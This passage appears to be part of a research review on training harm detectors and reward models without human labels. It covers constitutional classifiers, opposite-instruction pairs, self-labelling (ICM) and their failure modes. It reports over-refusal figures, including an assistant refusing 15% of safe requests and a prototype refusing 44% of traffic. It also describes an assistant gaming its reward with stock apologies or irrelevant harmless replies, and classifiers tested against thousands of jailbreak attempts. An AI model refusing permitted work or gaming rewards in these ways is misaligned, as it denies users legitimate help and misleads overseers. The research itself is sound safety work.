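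| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The assistant trained with human labels was the safest, but it refused about 15% of safe requests. The assistant trained with rules was about three points less safe and refused only 3% of them. Its F1 score was 1.3 points higher than that of the helpfulness-only assistant, which had no safety training, but this difference is within the uncertainty of the test. The benefit of the rules is clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. Llama Guard 2, an outside filter, classified 86% of the helpfulness-only assistant's responses as safe, compared with 95% for the assistant trained with rules and 99% for the one trained with human labels.

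Much of the over-refusal came from the mix of human data. The first assistant trained on the human labels refused every safe request in the test. The annotators had seldom included a refusal among the responses to safe requests, so the reward model had too few examples of bad refusals to learn from. Mu and colleagues had to add refusals by hand to make the baseline usable. The comparison therefore shows that rules are easier to repair than a labelled dataset, but it is weak evidence about whether the judge was more accurate than the annotators. When the human data was cut to 518 responses, the resulting assistant did worse than the one trained with rules, perhaps because that is too few labels for a reward model to learn when to refuse.

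### Pretraining or earlier safety labels

If a judge learned to recognise harm during its own safety training, its labels derive partly from earlier human harm labels. The best evidence against this explanation of judges' ability comes from Anthropic's pretrained judges. In their main experiments, Bai and colleagues and Kundu and colleagues used judges that had not been trained as assistants. The labels from Kundu and colleagues' judge produced a preference model that beat one trained on human harm labels. These judges received direct human judgements about harm only through the principles and a few worked examples.

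The 2022 judges are especially informative because their pretraining text almost certainly predates ChatGPT, released at the end of November that year, and would have contained few refusals by AI assistants. These models had probably learned what people consider harmful from ordinary writing, and the principle prompted them to use that knowledge. The judge in Google's experiment is weaker evidence because it had already been trained to follow instructions, possibly on some examples about safety.

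A model can recognise harm without avoiding it. OpenAI's most accurate judge was a helpful-only model whose training data contained no requests for unsafe content. It could reliably identify forbidden material, but it would also write such material when asked, and Mu and colleagues obtained some of their bad examples this way.

Researchers have since found that some helpful-only models, after answering a harmful request, disown the answer when the user asks about it. This may be left over from safety training, because developers often make a helpful-only model by training an existing assistant to stop refusing. Pretrained models have had no safety training, but some of them often refuse harmful requests after learning to follow instructions only from harmless maths problems, which suggests that they learned to refuse during pretraining. But the pretraining text of recent models may contain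 many refusals written by safety-trained assistants. Comparing judges of the same size whose pretraining text ended before and after the release of ChatGPT would help show how much these refusals contribute.

### Judges that read a policy at the time of use

The methods described so far use a written policy to produce labels or rewards for training. A judge can also read the policy each time it checks text, so a developer can change the rules without retraining. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents two such models, which anyone can download and run. They take a policy and some text, reason about how the policy applies, and label the text. OpenAI fine-tuned them from its gpt-oss reasoning models, so their performance can't show what a judge learns from pretraining alone.

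OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an internal test in which the judge receives several policies at once and must label the text correctly under all of them. Maginative's trade-press article *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of items right, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5.

These scores are lower than the pairwise accuracies above, but the two aren't directly comparable because a single mistake on any policy makes the whole item wrong. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy. With ten policies, it would be about 93%. The score therefore shows that the model often makes mistakes when it applies many rules at once, but it is a poor measure of how well the model applies a single rule.

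Labelled data is still useful even when a model can judge content by reading a policy. TechInformed reports that OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that reasoning about every item can be too slow or too expensive. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers, similar to those in its Moderation API, to find relevant content. An internal model that reads the policy then examines what they flag. This model can correct false alarms, but it never receives the harmful content that the classifiers miss.

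## Can the way two responses were generated supply the label?

A developer can ask a model for a harmless response and then a harmful one, and label the pair without reading either. The label is right only if the model followed both instructions. In 2023, labels made this way agreed with a reward model trained on human labels in only 54% to 60% of harmlessness pairs. By 2025, Anthropic had used a related method to train filters that blocked 95% of attempts to obtain information about chemical weapons, a much narrower task.

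### Critique and revision

In *Constitutional AI*, a model rewrites its own harmful responses before any AI feedback. Bai and colleagues give a helpful-only model a red-team prompt, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. In their example, the model recommends a made-up app. They then prompt the model to identify what is harmful about its response, and it replies that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Finally, they prompt it to rewrite the response without the harmful content. The model now advises strongly against the hack and warns of legal trouble.

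The original and the revision form a ready-made pair, with the revision as the better response. Bai and colleagues trained an assistant to imitate the revisions rather than using the pairs, but they did test whether revisions were more harmless. The model revised each response four times, with a randomly chosen principle each time, and preference models trained on human labels scored every version. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell.

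These averages don't show how often a revision was more harmless than the original, so a developer can't use them to estimate the labels' error rate. The later gains are also less certain, because preference models are less well calibrated at high scores. The researchers read the responses and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while later ones made less obvious improvements. A label comparing the original with the first revision is therefore probably more reliable than one comparing the third with the fourth.

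The researchers also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Small models wrote more harmless revisions when they wrote a critique first, but the critique made almost no difference for large models. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but its revisions were still generally more harmless than the original responses.

### Opposite instructions

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) generated both responses from scratch, using instructions with opposite meanings, instead of revising an existing response. They took about 40,000 red-team conversations from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, ignored the human labels, and made two copies of each. In one copy, the assistant's next turn began with a description such as "(harmless, helpful response)", and in the other with "(harmful, unhelpful response)". A pretrained LLaMA model from Meta continued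 both copies, and they labeled the response to the first description as preferred.

The researchers wrote 16 pairs of descriptions and picked one pair at random for each conversation. They kept the wording within each pair similar so that the responses would differ in harm but as little as possible otherwise. To increase the contrast, they gave the assistant's earlier turns the opposite description, so a response marked as ethical followed turns marked as unethical.

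They compared this method with a judge that applied the principles from *Constitutional AI* to two responses generated from the same ordinary prompt. The table shows how often the resulting preference models agreed with people on 2,000 harmlessness pairs. The column headings give the size of the model that produced the training data.

| Source of the labels | 7 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
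|---|---|---|
| Opposite instructions | 52.4% | 55.9% |
| Judge without worked examples | 35.6% | 45.7% |
| Judge with worked examples | 40.6% | 57.0% |

Opposite instructions worked better than a small judge, but 52.4% is barely above chance for a test of this size. The human labels were noisy. If they were right 75% of the time and the errors were independent, the true accuracies for opposite instructions would be only about 55% and 62%. With worked examples, the larger judge did about as well as opposite instructions.

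The assistants trained with these preference models showed a clearer benefit. GPT-4 rated the assistant trained on opposite instructions as more harmless than the one trained with the judge (without worked examples) in 85% of comparisons with data from the smaller model, and in 60% with data from the larger model. Human raters also favoured that assistant in both cases, but only slightly with the larger model. A preference model that ranks typical pairs poorly may still give useful scores when responses differ a lot.

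Two further experiments help explain the advantage. In the first, Yang and colleagues kept the responses written under opposite instructions but had the judge relabel them. GPT-4 preferred the assistant trained on the original labels in 86% of harmlessness comparisons with the 7-billion-parameter model, and in 55% with the 30-billion-parameter one. The smaller model was therefore much better at writing a contrast than at recognising one, while the larger model was only slightly better.

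In the second, the judge compared two responses generated with the positive description. GPT-4 still preferred the assistant trained on opposite instructions 81% of the time, so the benefit came from the contrast and not from the positive description alone.

### When the contrast doesn't appear

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 pairs, and the intended contrast appears in 800 of them. In the other 200 (20%), the model refuses both times or gives similar harmful advice both times. Any small difference in harm is then unrelated to the instructions, so about half of these 200 labels are wrong, or 10% of all the labels.

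If the errors are spread evenly, a preference model can still learn the right order. It should give the better response a 90% chance of being preferred instead of 100%, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2 between the scores. But if all 200 failures involve requests about medicines, the labels for that subject are random, and the model learns nothing from them about which medical responses are harmful.

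The labels from opposite instructions were much noisier. Yang and colleagues compared them with a reward model trained on human labels, which agreed with 54% of the harmlessness labels from the smaller model and 60% of those from the larger one. If the reward model were always right, the contrast would have failed in 92% of the smaller model's pairs and 80% of the larger model's. If it were right only 70% of the time, with independent errors, the failure rates would be 80% and 50%.

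A stronger contrast would make the labels more accurate, but it would also make the two responses in each pair easier to tell apart. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the harmlessness of responses to any one prompt follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the opposite instructions move the two averages 3 units apart, the label is right in 98% of pairs. But the two responses are within 0.2 units of each other in only about 1% of pairs, compared with 11% when both come from the same prompt.

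Both methods label these close pairs unreliably. In the researchers' simulations, opposite instructions gave the right label for 57.4% of close pairs, and a judge with errors as large as the variation between responses was right for 52.8%. A developer can produce accurate labels by making the contrast extreme, but the training data will then contain few examples of the fine distinctions the detector may need to make later.

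### Larger models and better prompts

ALMoST, a method from the South Korean company NAVER and its academic partners, labels responses without asking a model for a harmful one. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, assumed that a response is likely to be better if it comes from a larger model or from a prompt with more or better example conversations. They ranked five combinations of LLaMA model and prompt in advance, from a 30-billion-parameter model with three carefully written conversations down to a 7-billion-parameter model with a single conversation. Each combination answered about 10,000 model-written requests, and of two responses to the same request, the one from the higher-ranked combination was labelled better.

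The resulting reward model scored 76.0% on Anthropic's 221 comparisons, but only 67.2% on the 58 about harmlessness (39 correct, with a margin of error of about 12 points), its lowest score in any category. The low score isn't surprising, because a larger model may give better instructions for doing something dangerous. The method favours harmlessness mainly through its example conversations, most of which Anthropic wrote to show a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

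The assumption isn't always right about general quality either. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each combination with Alpaca, another assistant, in 160 judgements. A 7-billion-parameter model with the better conversations won 52 times, while a 30-billion-parameter model with more of the ordinary ones won 39. Two of the five combinations used in training differed only in whether a 7-billion-parameter model saw three conversations or one. Each won 12 times, so the label ranking one above the other may be close to random.

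To reduce the noise, the researchers removed responses with phrases such as "I don't know" and pairs in which the supposedly better response was unusually short, unless it was longer than the other one. They also trained a second reward model on votes from Stack Exchange and removed pairs when its ranking didn't match the label.

Without the phrase and length filter, the full method's accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons fell from 65.2% to 55.5%. Always choosing the longer response would have scored 59.4%, so the ranking of the five combinations was a weak source of labels without the filter. The filter could do damage if a developer used it to detect harm, because the best response to a dangerous request may be a short refusal.

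### A good answer to a different question

Another way to produce a worse response is to answer a different request from the one the user made. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) did this in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, a paper from Meta. They had a model answer a user's request, write a similar request with a different meaning, and answer that one too. If a user asks for the best phone plan for someone who rarely makes calls, the altered request might be about someone who calls all day. The second answer can be fluent and accurate but still worse for the original user.

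The researchers used these pairs to train a judge that explains its reasoning before choosing. The judge made up to 15 attempts at each pair, and they kept one that reached the intended verdict. If every attempt failed, they discarded the pair, which probably removed some wrong labels along with some difficult but correct ones. They then trained the judge on the attempts they had kept and repeated the process.

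After five rounds, the judge's overall score on *RewardBench* rose from 75.4% to 88.3%, and its safety score rose from 69.2% to 91.5%, close to the 92.8% of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 model. But all the requests used to train Meta's judge came from a reasoning category, so the training data contained little about harm. The next table shows the judge's safety score after training on pairs from different sources.

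| Training pairs | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.2% |
| Maths problems | 79.4% |
| Reasoning requests | 84.2% |
| Coding requests | 85.3% |
| Anthropic's red-team comparisons, with human harm labels | 87.0% |

Training on maths problems, which contain no information about harm, raised the judge's safety score by ten points. The judge started as the assistant version of Llama 3 70B, which had already had safety training. Practice in comparing responses probably helped it use what it already knew about harm, so the result is weak evidence that pairs of this kind can teach a model to recognise harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a starting model whose judgements are already reasonable.

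The method could also produce wrong labels for dangerous requests. If a user asks how to poison a dog, the altered request might be how to protect a dog from poison. Advice on protecting a dog is less harmful than instructions for poisoning one, but the method would label the advice as worse.

Wang and colleagues also tried asking the model directly for a bad response. This gave an overall *RewardBench* score of 80.7%, compared with 83.8% for the altered request. They don't establish why, but a deliberately bad response may contain obvious signs that it is bad, which would let a judge choose correctly without considering how well each response answers the request.

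### Differences other than harm

Pairs can also be misleading when both responses are safe. If a user wants a soup recipe, a model told to be harmful may write a rude reply or just another recipe. One response is still labelled less harmful, so the detector learns to penalise rudeness in the first case and learns from a random label in the second. Starting with red-team prompts reduces this problem, but some of those prompts are harmless too.

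The preferred response may be less harmful but also differ in tone. Yang and colleagues removed many references to politeness from their descriptions because the trained assistant quickly learned to raise its reward by starting most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry". When the descriptions mentioned only harmlessness, the assistant often gave harmless replies that had nothing to do with the conversation. The reward model had failed to distinguish declining a bad request from ignoring what the user said.

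Length can differ as well. On ordinary requests, the assistant trained on pairs the smaller model wrote under opposite instructions averaged 118 tokens, compared with 35 for the assistant trained with the judge. Longer answers are often more helpful, so this doesn't prove that the labels rewarded length for its own sake. A developer could check by measuring accuracy on pairs in which the better response is shorter.

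The instructions can also leave traces in the responses. In one pair, a user wants to make an insulting claim about someone, and the response written under the harmful description encourages the user "even though there's absolutely no justification for the claim". That response sounds exaggeratedly villainous, while a dangerous answer in real use may be calm and matter-of-fact. A detector trained on such pairs could learn to recognise the exaggerated tone and miss dangerous answers that lack it.

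The low accuracy on Anthropic's human-labelled pairs is consistent with this problem, but noisy labels could also explain it. Testing the detector on new pairs made with the same opposite instructions would help distinguish these explanations. High accuracy on those pairs but low accuracy on Anthropic's would suggest that the detector had learned traces of the instructions, while low accuracy on both would suggest noisy labels.

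### Classifiers trained from a written policy

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers use the same basic idea to label single texts instead of pairs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. A helpful-only model wrote requests in each category, then harmful and harmless responses to them. The instructions used to generate each text determined its label.

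A helpful-only model sometimes refuses anyway, which would put a harmless refusal among the examples of harmful text. The researchers therefore had another model remove these refusals. They translated and paraphrased the remaining examples, and added versions that used known jailbreak techniques. They also included harmless text collected from contractors. One classifier learned to check requests, and another learned to check responses as the assistant writes them, so it can stop a harmful response partway through.

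The permitted categories supply harmless examples on the same subject as the harmful ones. Without them, a classifier could do well in training by flagging anything about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found that specifying permitted content was essential for limiting over-refusal.

The researchers tested the chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of the training data. An assistant protected by the classifiers blocked more than 95% of these, compared with 14% for the same assistant without them. The 95% may be slightly too high, because the researchers used their collection of jailbreak attempts to choose the classifiers' thresholds. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

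An earlier prototype refused about 44% of real traffic under a broader policy that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers then expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and created more varied training examples. With these changes, classifiers for the broader policy refused about 1.7%. In separate experiments, detection improved with larger classifiers, more training data and more ways of altering the examples.

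These classifiers were far more successful than the preference models trained on opposite instructions, but the tasks are very different. Anthropic used stronger models and a detailed policy on a few subjects, whereas Yang and colleagues used short descriptions to cover everything from insults to crime. The classifiers' success therefore doesn't show that the method would work for harms that are harder to define.

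In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the synthetic training data but had the classifier judge each response together with the request. In their final system, a simple classifier screens every exchange using the assistant's own activations, and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage that takes more compute. The whole system uses less than a fortieth of the compute of their first classifier to judge the two together.

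It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 50 exchanges in every 100,000. If only 1 exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with such weapons, at least 49 of those 50 flags would be false alarms. Even so, the system would wrongly interrupt fewer than 1 in 2,000 harmless exchanges.

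## Can a model infer harmlessness labels from consistency alone?

A pretrained model can label pairs of responses by searching for the set of labels that fit together best, and then be trained on those labels. In 2025, a detector trained this way matched people's choice of the more "helpful and harmless" response 68.0% of the time, slightly more often than one trained on human labels. The method still needs a description of what to judge, and it works only if the model already represents that quality clearly. The published tests either combine harmlessness with other qualities or evaluate something other than an assistant's responses.

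### Scoring a set of labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their method internal coherence maximisation, or ICM. It starts with unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and looks for the best way to mark them true or false. The score of a set of labels D is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D), or mutual predictability, measures how well the pretrained model can predict each label from the rest. The algorithm hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the log probability the model assigns to the hidden label. P(D) is the sum of these log probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α balances the two terms, and Wen and colleagues start with a value of 50.

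They illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are short programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing them without solving the problem. Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do claims 3 and 4, so exactly one of each pair must be true. The probabilities in the table's second column are made up to show how the arithmetic works.

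| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | 50 × P | Contradictions | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.80 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| All true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The third row scores poorly because a model given an example of honesty labeled harmless won't predict the same label for cheating. The second row reverses every label in the first, and its labels are also consistent with one another. It scores lower than the first only because the model has learned what "harmless" means. If the claims used an invented word instead, the first two rows could tie, and the algorithm would have no way to choose between them.

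The last row has the highest score, even though its labels are useless. (The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, which gives 4.) When every label is the same, each one is easy to predict, and with α at 50 the penalty for contradictions is too small to offset this. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly.

### The search

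Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim, favouring unlabelled ones that are logically linked to those already labelled. It can also return to a labelled claim and correct an earlier mistake.
3. It gives the claim whichever label the model finds more probable in view of the other labels. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent combinations for the two claims and takes the one with the highest score.
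4. It keeps the change if U has risen. If U has fallen, it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in U and T is a "temperature" that drops as the search goes on.

Accepting some changes that lower the score early on helps the search escape a poor start. With the paper's settings, the algorithm accepts a drop of 2 about 82% of the time at the first step and 21% of the time after 1,000 steps. On the pairs of assistant responses described below, the search took about two steps per claim. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the pretrained model on the finished labels to make a detector.

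The researchers still supply the claims, the rule about contradictions and the description "more helpful and harmless". They suggest a developer could replace the description with a written principle, like those in *Constitutional AI*, and have people check that the model interprets it as intended.

### The Alpaca test

Wen and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca, a dataset of user requests, such as one for a medium-difficulty sudoku puzzle, with two responses each. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama 70B models on labels from different sources, using 2,048 items for training and 933 for testing. A majority vote of four people determined the correct answer for each test item, while each human training label came from one person. The table also includes contrast-consistent search, an earlier method that trains without labels.

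| Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ICM | 68.0% |
| People | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% |
| None (contrast-consistent search) | 53.0% |

With 933 items, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the 2.5-point lead over human labels could be due to chance. The paper's smaller margins, about 0.6 points, cover only the variation between training runs. A safer conclusion is that the model's own labels were about as useful as one person's. A vote of four people can also be wrong, so the 68.0% doesn't show how often the detector was right.

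The test doesn't score helpfulness and harmlessness separately. If most of the requests resemble the sudoku one, two responses will usually differ in helpfulness rather than harmlessness, and a detector could reach 68% with little ability to identify harm.

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues made sets of labels as accurate as ICM's but with randomly placed errors. Models prompted with ICM's labels always did better than models prompted with these. The researchers suspect that this is because ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If they are right, ICM's errors are systematic. A model that misunderstands some kind of harm will mislabel it consistently, and collecting more of its labels won't correct the mistake.

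### An assistant trained on self-labelled comparisons

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They used 5,000 pairs of outputs and the description "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". The pairs were too long for many to fit in one prompt, so they changed the algorithm. The pretrained model first labels all the data. The algorithm then divides the data into parts, trains a copy of the model on all the parts but one, and has that copy relabel the remaining part. When two labels contradict each other, the algorithm keeps the one the model is more confident about.

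The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on the human labels that Anthropic uses for its commercial models. They then trained an assistant with each reward model for 250,000 episodes (single attempts at a task). A reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored the two assistants' responses to the prompts in *RewardBench*. The assistants had similar average scores, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

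The scoring model came from Anthropic's production system, which involves some human supervision, so the experiment removed human labels from the training but not from the evaluation. Refusals by earlier assistants in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining text may also have influenced its labels. The safety result appears only as a bar in a graph, without separate scores for dangerous requests and harmless requests that resemble them. The training tasks were mathematics, code and following instructions, so the safety score measures how that training carried over to other kinds of requests.

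The Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 of its own labels averaged 79% on *RewardBench*, less than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. The gap was widest on two difficult sets of test questions, about chat and mathematics. The model trained on its own labels was 6% better than one trained on only 512 human labels. A developer who can afford only a few hundred human labels would therefore gain most from the method.

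### The poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible for their method. They had another model write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the word "sun", and they defined that poem as the better one. They told the labelling model only to judge which poem was better, and its labels were no more accurate than chance.

A person who saw a few labelled pairs would soon notice this rule, and once most of the labels followed it, a model could probably predict the others. The sun labels might therefore also score highly. But the search is unlikely to find them, because it starts from a few random labels and then follows the model's own concept of a good poem, which has nothing to do with the sun.

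Wen and colleagues conclude that the method can find only concepts that are salient to the pretrained model, those it readily applies when it reads the description. Cruelty and violence are probably salient as forms of harm, but a developer's particular policy may not be. For example, no model could infer from the word "harmless" exactly which chemistry questions Anthropic's constitutional classifiers should allow. The developer would have to write the policy into the description, and the method would then be a way of applying written principles.

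### Other features that are just as consistent

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which relies much more heavily on consistency. It turns each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the model's activations for both. It then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to estimate from the activations the probability p that each text is true. The loss for one question is

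loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If the probe outputs 0.5 both times, the loss is 0.25, because the outputs are consistent but not confident. The method assumes that few features other than truth satisfy both conditions.

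Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the consistency conditions perfectly. Suppose a probe gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 whenever a question contains the word "banana", and the reverse whenever it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. ICM's rule against contradictions has the same weakness, because labels that always favor the longer response never contradict each other either.

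The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then classified the reviews as positive or negative with only 50% accuracy. The other two methods and many of the CCS probes had learned to detect the added word instead.

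In a more realistic version, each prompt included a character's opinion of the review, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A harm detector could make the same mistake when a user insists that a dangerous request is for a good cause. Farquhar and colleagues expected later consistency-based methods to have similar problems, including confusing a model's knowledge with the beliefs of someone in the text.

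Wen and colleagues accept this criticism of CCS and reply that mutual predictability solves the problem. It does rule out arbitrary labels, because a model can't guess a hidden label when the others follow no pattern. But a model could easily predict "Banana" and "Shed" labels from one another, or labels based on length or politeness. Mutual predictability therefore narrows the choice to patterns the model can recognise, and the description and the model's habits then determine which one it uses. The Alpaca results suggest this often works, since CCS barely beat chance there even though the researchers used the correct answers to pick its best layer and decide which direction meant "true".

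*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect good results. It treats ICM and several related methods as ways to find the behaviour that is most probable overall under the pretrained model. The paper argues that this model is the best available guide because it was trained on the largest available sample of data. It describes the full process, including pretraining, as semi-supervised. On this account, ICM should do well where most writing reflects sound judgements about harm, but it could not correct a mistake that most writers share.

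### An attempt to reproduce the result

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the published ICM code on Alpaca with settings the original researchers had confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished labelling 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems. A developer with no human labels couldn't see the peak, so wouldn't know when to stop.

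This suggests that the published algorithm is fragile, but it doesn't show that the original result was wrong. One of Wen's co-authors had reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The algorithm is also slow because each step requires the model to predict every label assigned so far, so doubling the number of examples roughly quadruples the work. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors.

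Much simpler methods did nearly as well. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled example scored within one point of a prompt full of correctly labelled examples. The model must have learned very little from the correct labels about what makes a response better. The example probably helped by showing the model what kind of answer to give.

Enforcing consistency also helped. Suppose the model gives "A is better than B" a 70% probability of being true and "B is better than A" 62%. If the algorithm judged the claims separately, it would label both true. If only one can be true, it picks the first, which cancels out the model's tendency to agree with whatever it reads. This tendency would explain why Wen and colleagues found that ICM on Alpaca almost always gave every claim the same label when they removed the consistency rule. Shrivastava and colleagues found that fine-tuning on labels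 corrected this way, without any search, almost matched fine-tuning on human labels.

Human labels regained their advantage when the researchers increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Models trained on correct labels gained around ten points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly failed to improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. The researchers didn't test ICM at this size. They suggest that a large set of correct labels teaches a model something new, while a model's own labels can only bring out what it has already learned.

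### Toxic comments and malicious commands

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unsupervised methods under less favourable conditions. Their methods were CCS, several other probes and bootstrapping, in which a model's predictions from one round become the examples in the next round's prompt. They left out ICM because of the compute it requires, but earlier work had found bootstrapping's labels about as accurate as ICM's.

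In one test on comments from news sites, the methods did well when the prompt was about whether a comment was toxic. But when the prompt was about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Toxicity seems to be more salient, and the probes detected it regardless of the prompt. A developer who wanted to detect one kind of harm could end up with a detector for another, and its output might look reasonable.

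Another test used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as they might be in real use, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. Comparing two responses avoids this imbalance because every pair supplies one true claim and one false one. A filter that judges responses one at a time can still face it.

The best detector of malicious commands was a probe trained on human-labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Its AUROC was 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. The probe had apparently learned to distinguish true statements from false ones in general, including the claim that a sequence of commands was suspicious.

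The researchers also mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions, which have no agreed answer. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. If the same holds for harm, a detector's confidence won't show which requests are contested. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like these can go unnoticed, because people are most likely to use unsupervised methods where they have no correct labels to check the results against.

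### Right and wrong acts

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) is the closest test of harm on its own. They ran ICM on four pretrained models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, using claims about everyday behaviour. In one example, the model judges whether feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog was clearly wrong. On 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgements, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. They were more accurate than labels from the same companies' chat models and roughly as accurate as those from models fine-tuned on human labels.

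Results on a second benchmark, ETHICS, depended on the kind of judgement. The table shows accuracy before and after ICM for two of the models.

| Type of question | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an everyday act is wrong | 65% to 86% | 67% to 96% |
| Which of two outcomes is more pleasant | 52% to 60% | 49% to 60% |

Judging an assistant's response can require both recognizing obvious wrongs, such as a request for help with poisoning a dog, and weighing consequences, such as which of two partial answers would do more damage. ICM was weakest at weighing consequences. Both benchmarks were also public before these models appeared, so the pretraining text may have included some of the answers.

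ICM reportedly cut errors on 8,094 statements about human rights from 12.0% to 4.1%. Each statement affirms a right for a particular group, such as "women have the right to equal pay", and the test measures how consistently the model agrees. A method that marked every statement true would make no errors. ICM can collapse in this way, so the result is weak evidence that it reduces bias.

None of these experiments isolates harmlessness in an assistant's responses. Researchers could do so by running ICM twice on the 500 comparisons from Kundu and colleagues for which four crowdworkers agreed on the less harmful response, once with the description "less harmful" and once with "more helpful". Where one response complies with a dangerous request and the other declines, the labels should reverse between runs. If they stayed the same, the labels would reflect a general impression of quality, and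 the description would have very little effect on them.

### Rewards read directly from pretrained models

Some researchers skip the labels and calculate a reward from the probabilities that a language model gives to text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that every model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward of this kind, which they call an endogenous reward. In a simple version, each token earns the logarithm of its probability:

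reward = log P(token, given the text so far)

Under this formula, an assistant gets the highest average reward for a token by always choosing the most probable one, so training pushes it towards bland, predictable text. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this problem triviality bias. Its correction compares a general model with a specialist trained on good examples of the desired kind of writing, and makes a further adjustment that depends on the token's probability. Someone has to choose those examples, so the method still depends on human judgement.

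The paper is about open-ended writing, and the formula has a more basic problem with harm. A probable response is one that often follows such a request in the training text. After a question on a lock-picking forum, the most probable response may well be instructions.

Comparing the probabilities two models give a response can also produce a reward. If model 1 gives a response a probability of 2% and model 2 gives it 6%, the reward is log(6/2), or about 1.1. Up to a scaling factor and a constant for each prompt, this is the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2 through further training. A developer could get a reward for harmlessness by comparing a pretrained model with a safety-trained assistant, but that reward would still depend on any human harm labels used to train the assistant.

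Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used this method to compare Google's Gemma 2 models with Meta's Llama 3 models. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. In all 21 combinations of models, the reward for moving from Gemma to Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". Similarly, in the pretrained versions they examined, Llama favoured words about individual achievement and Gemma words about relationships.

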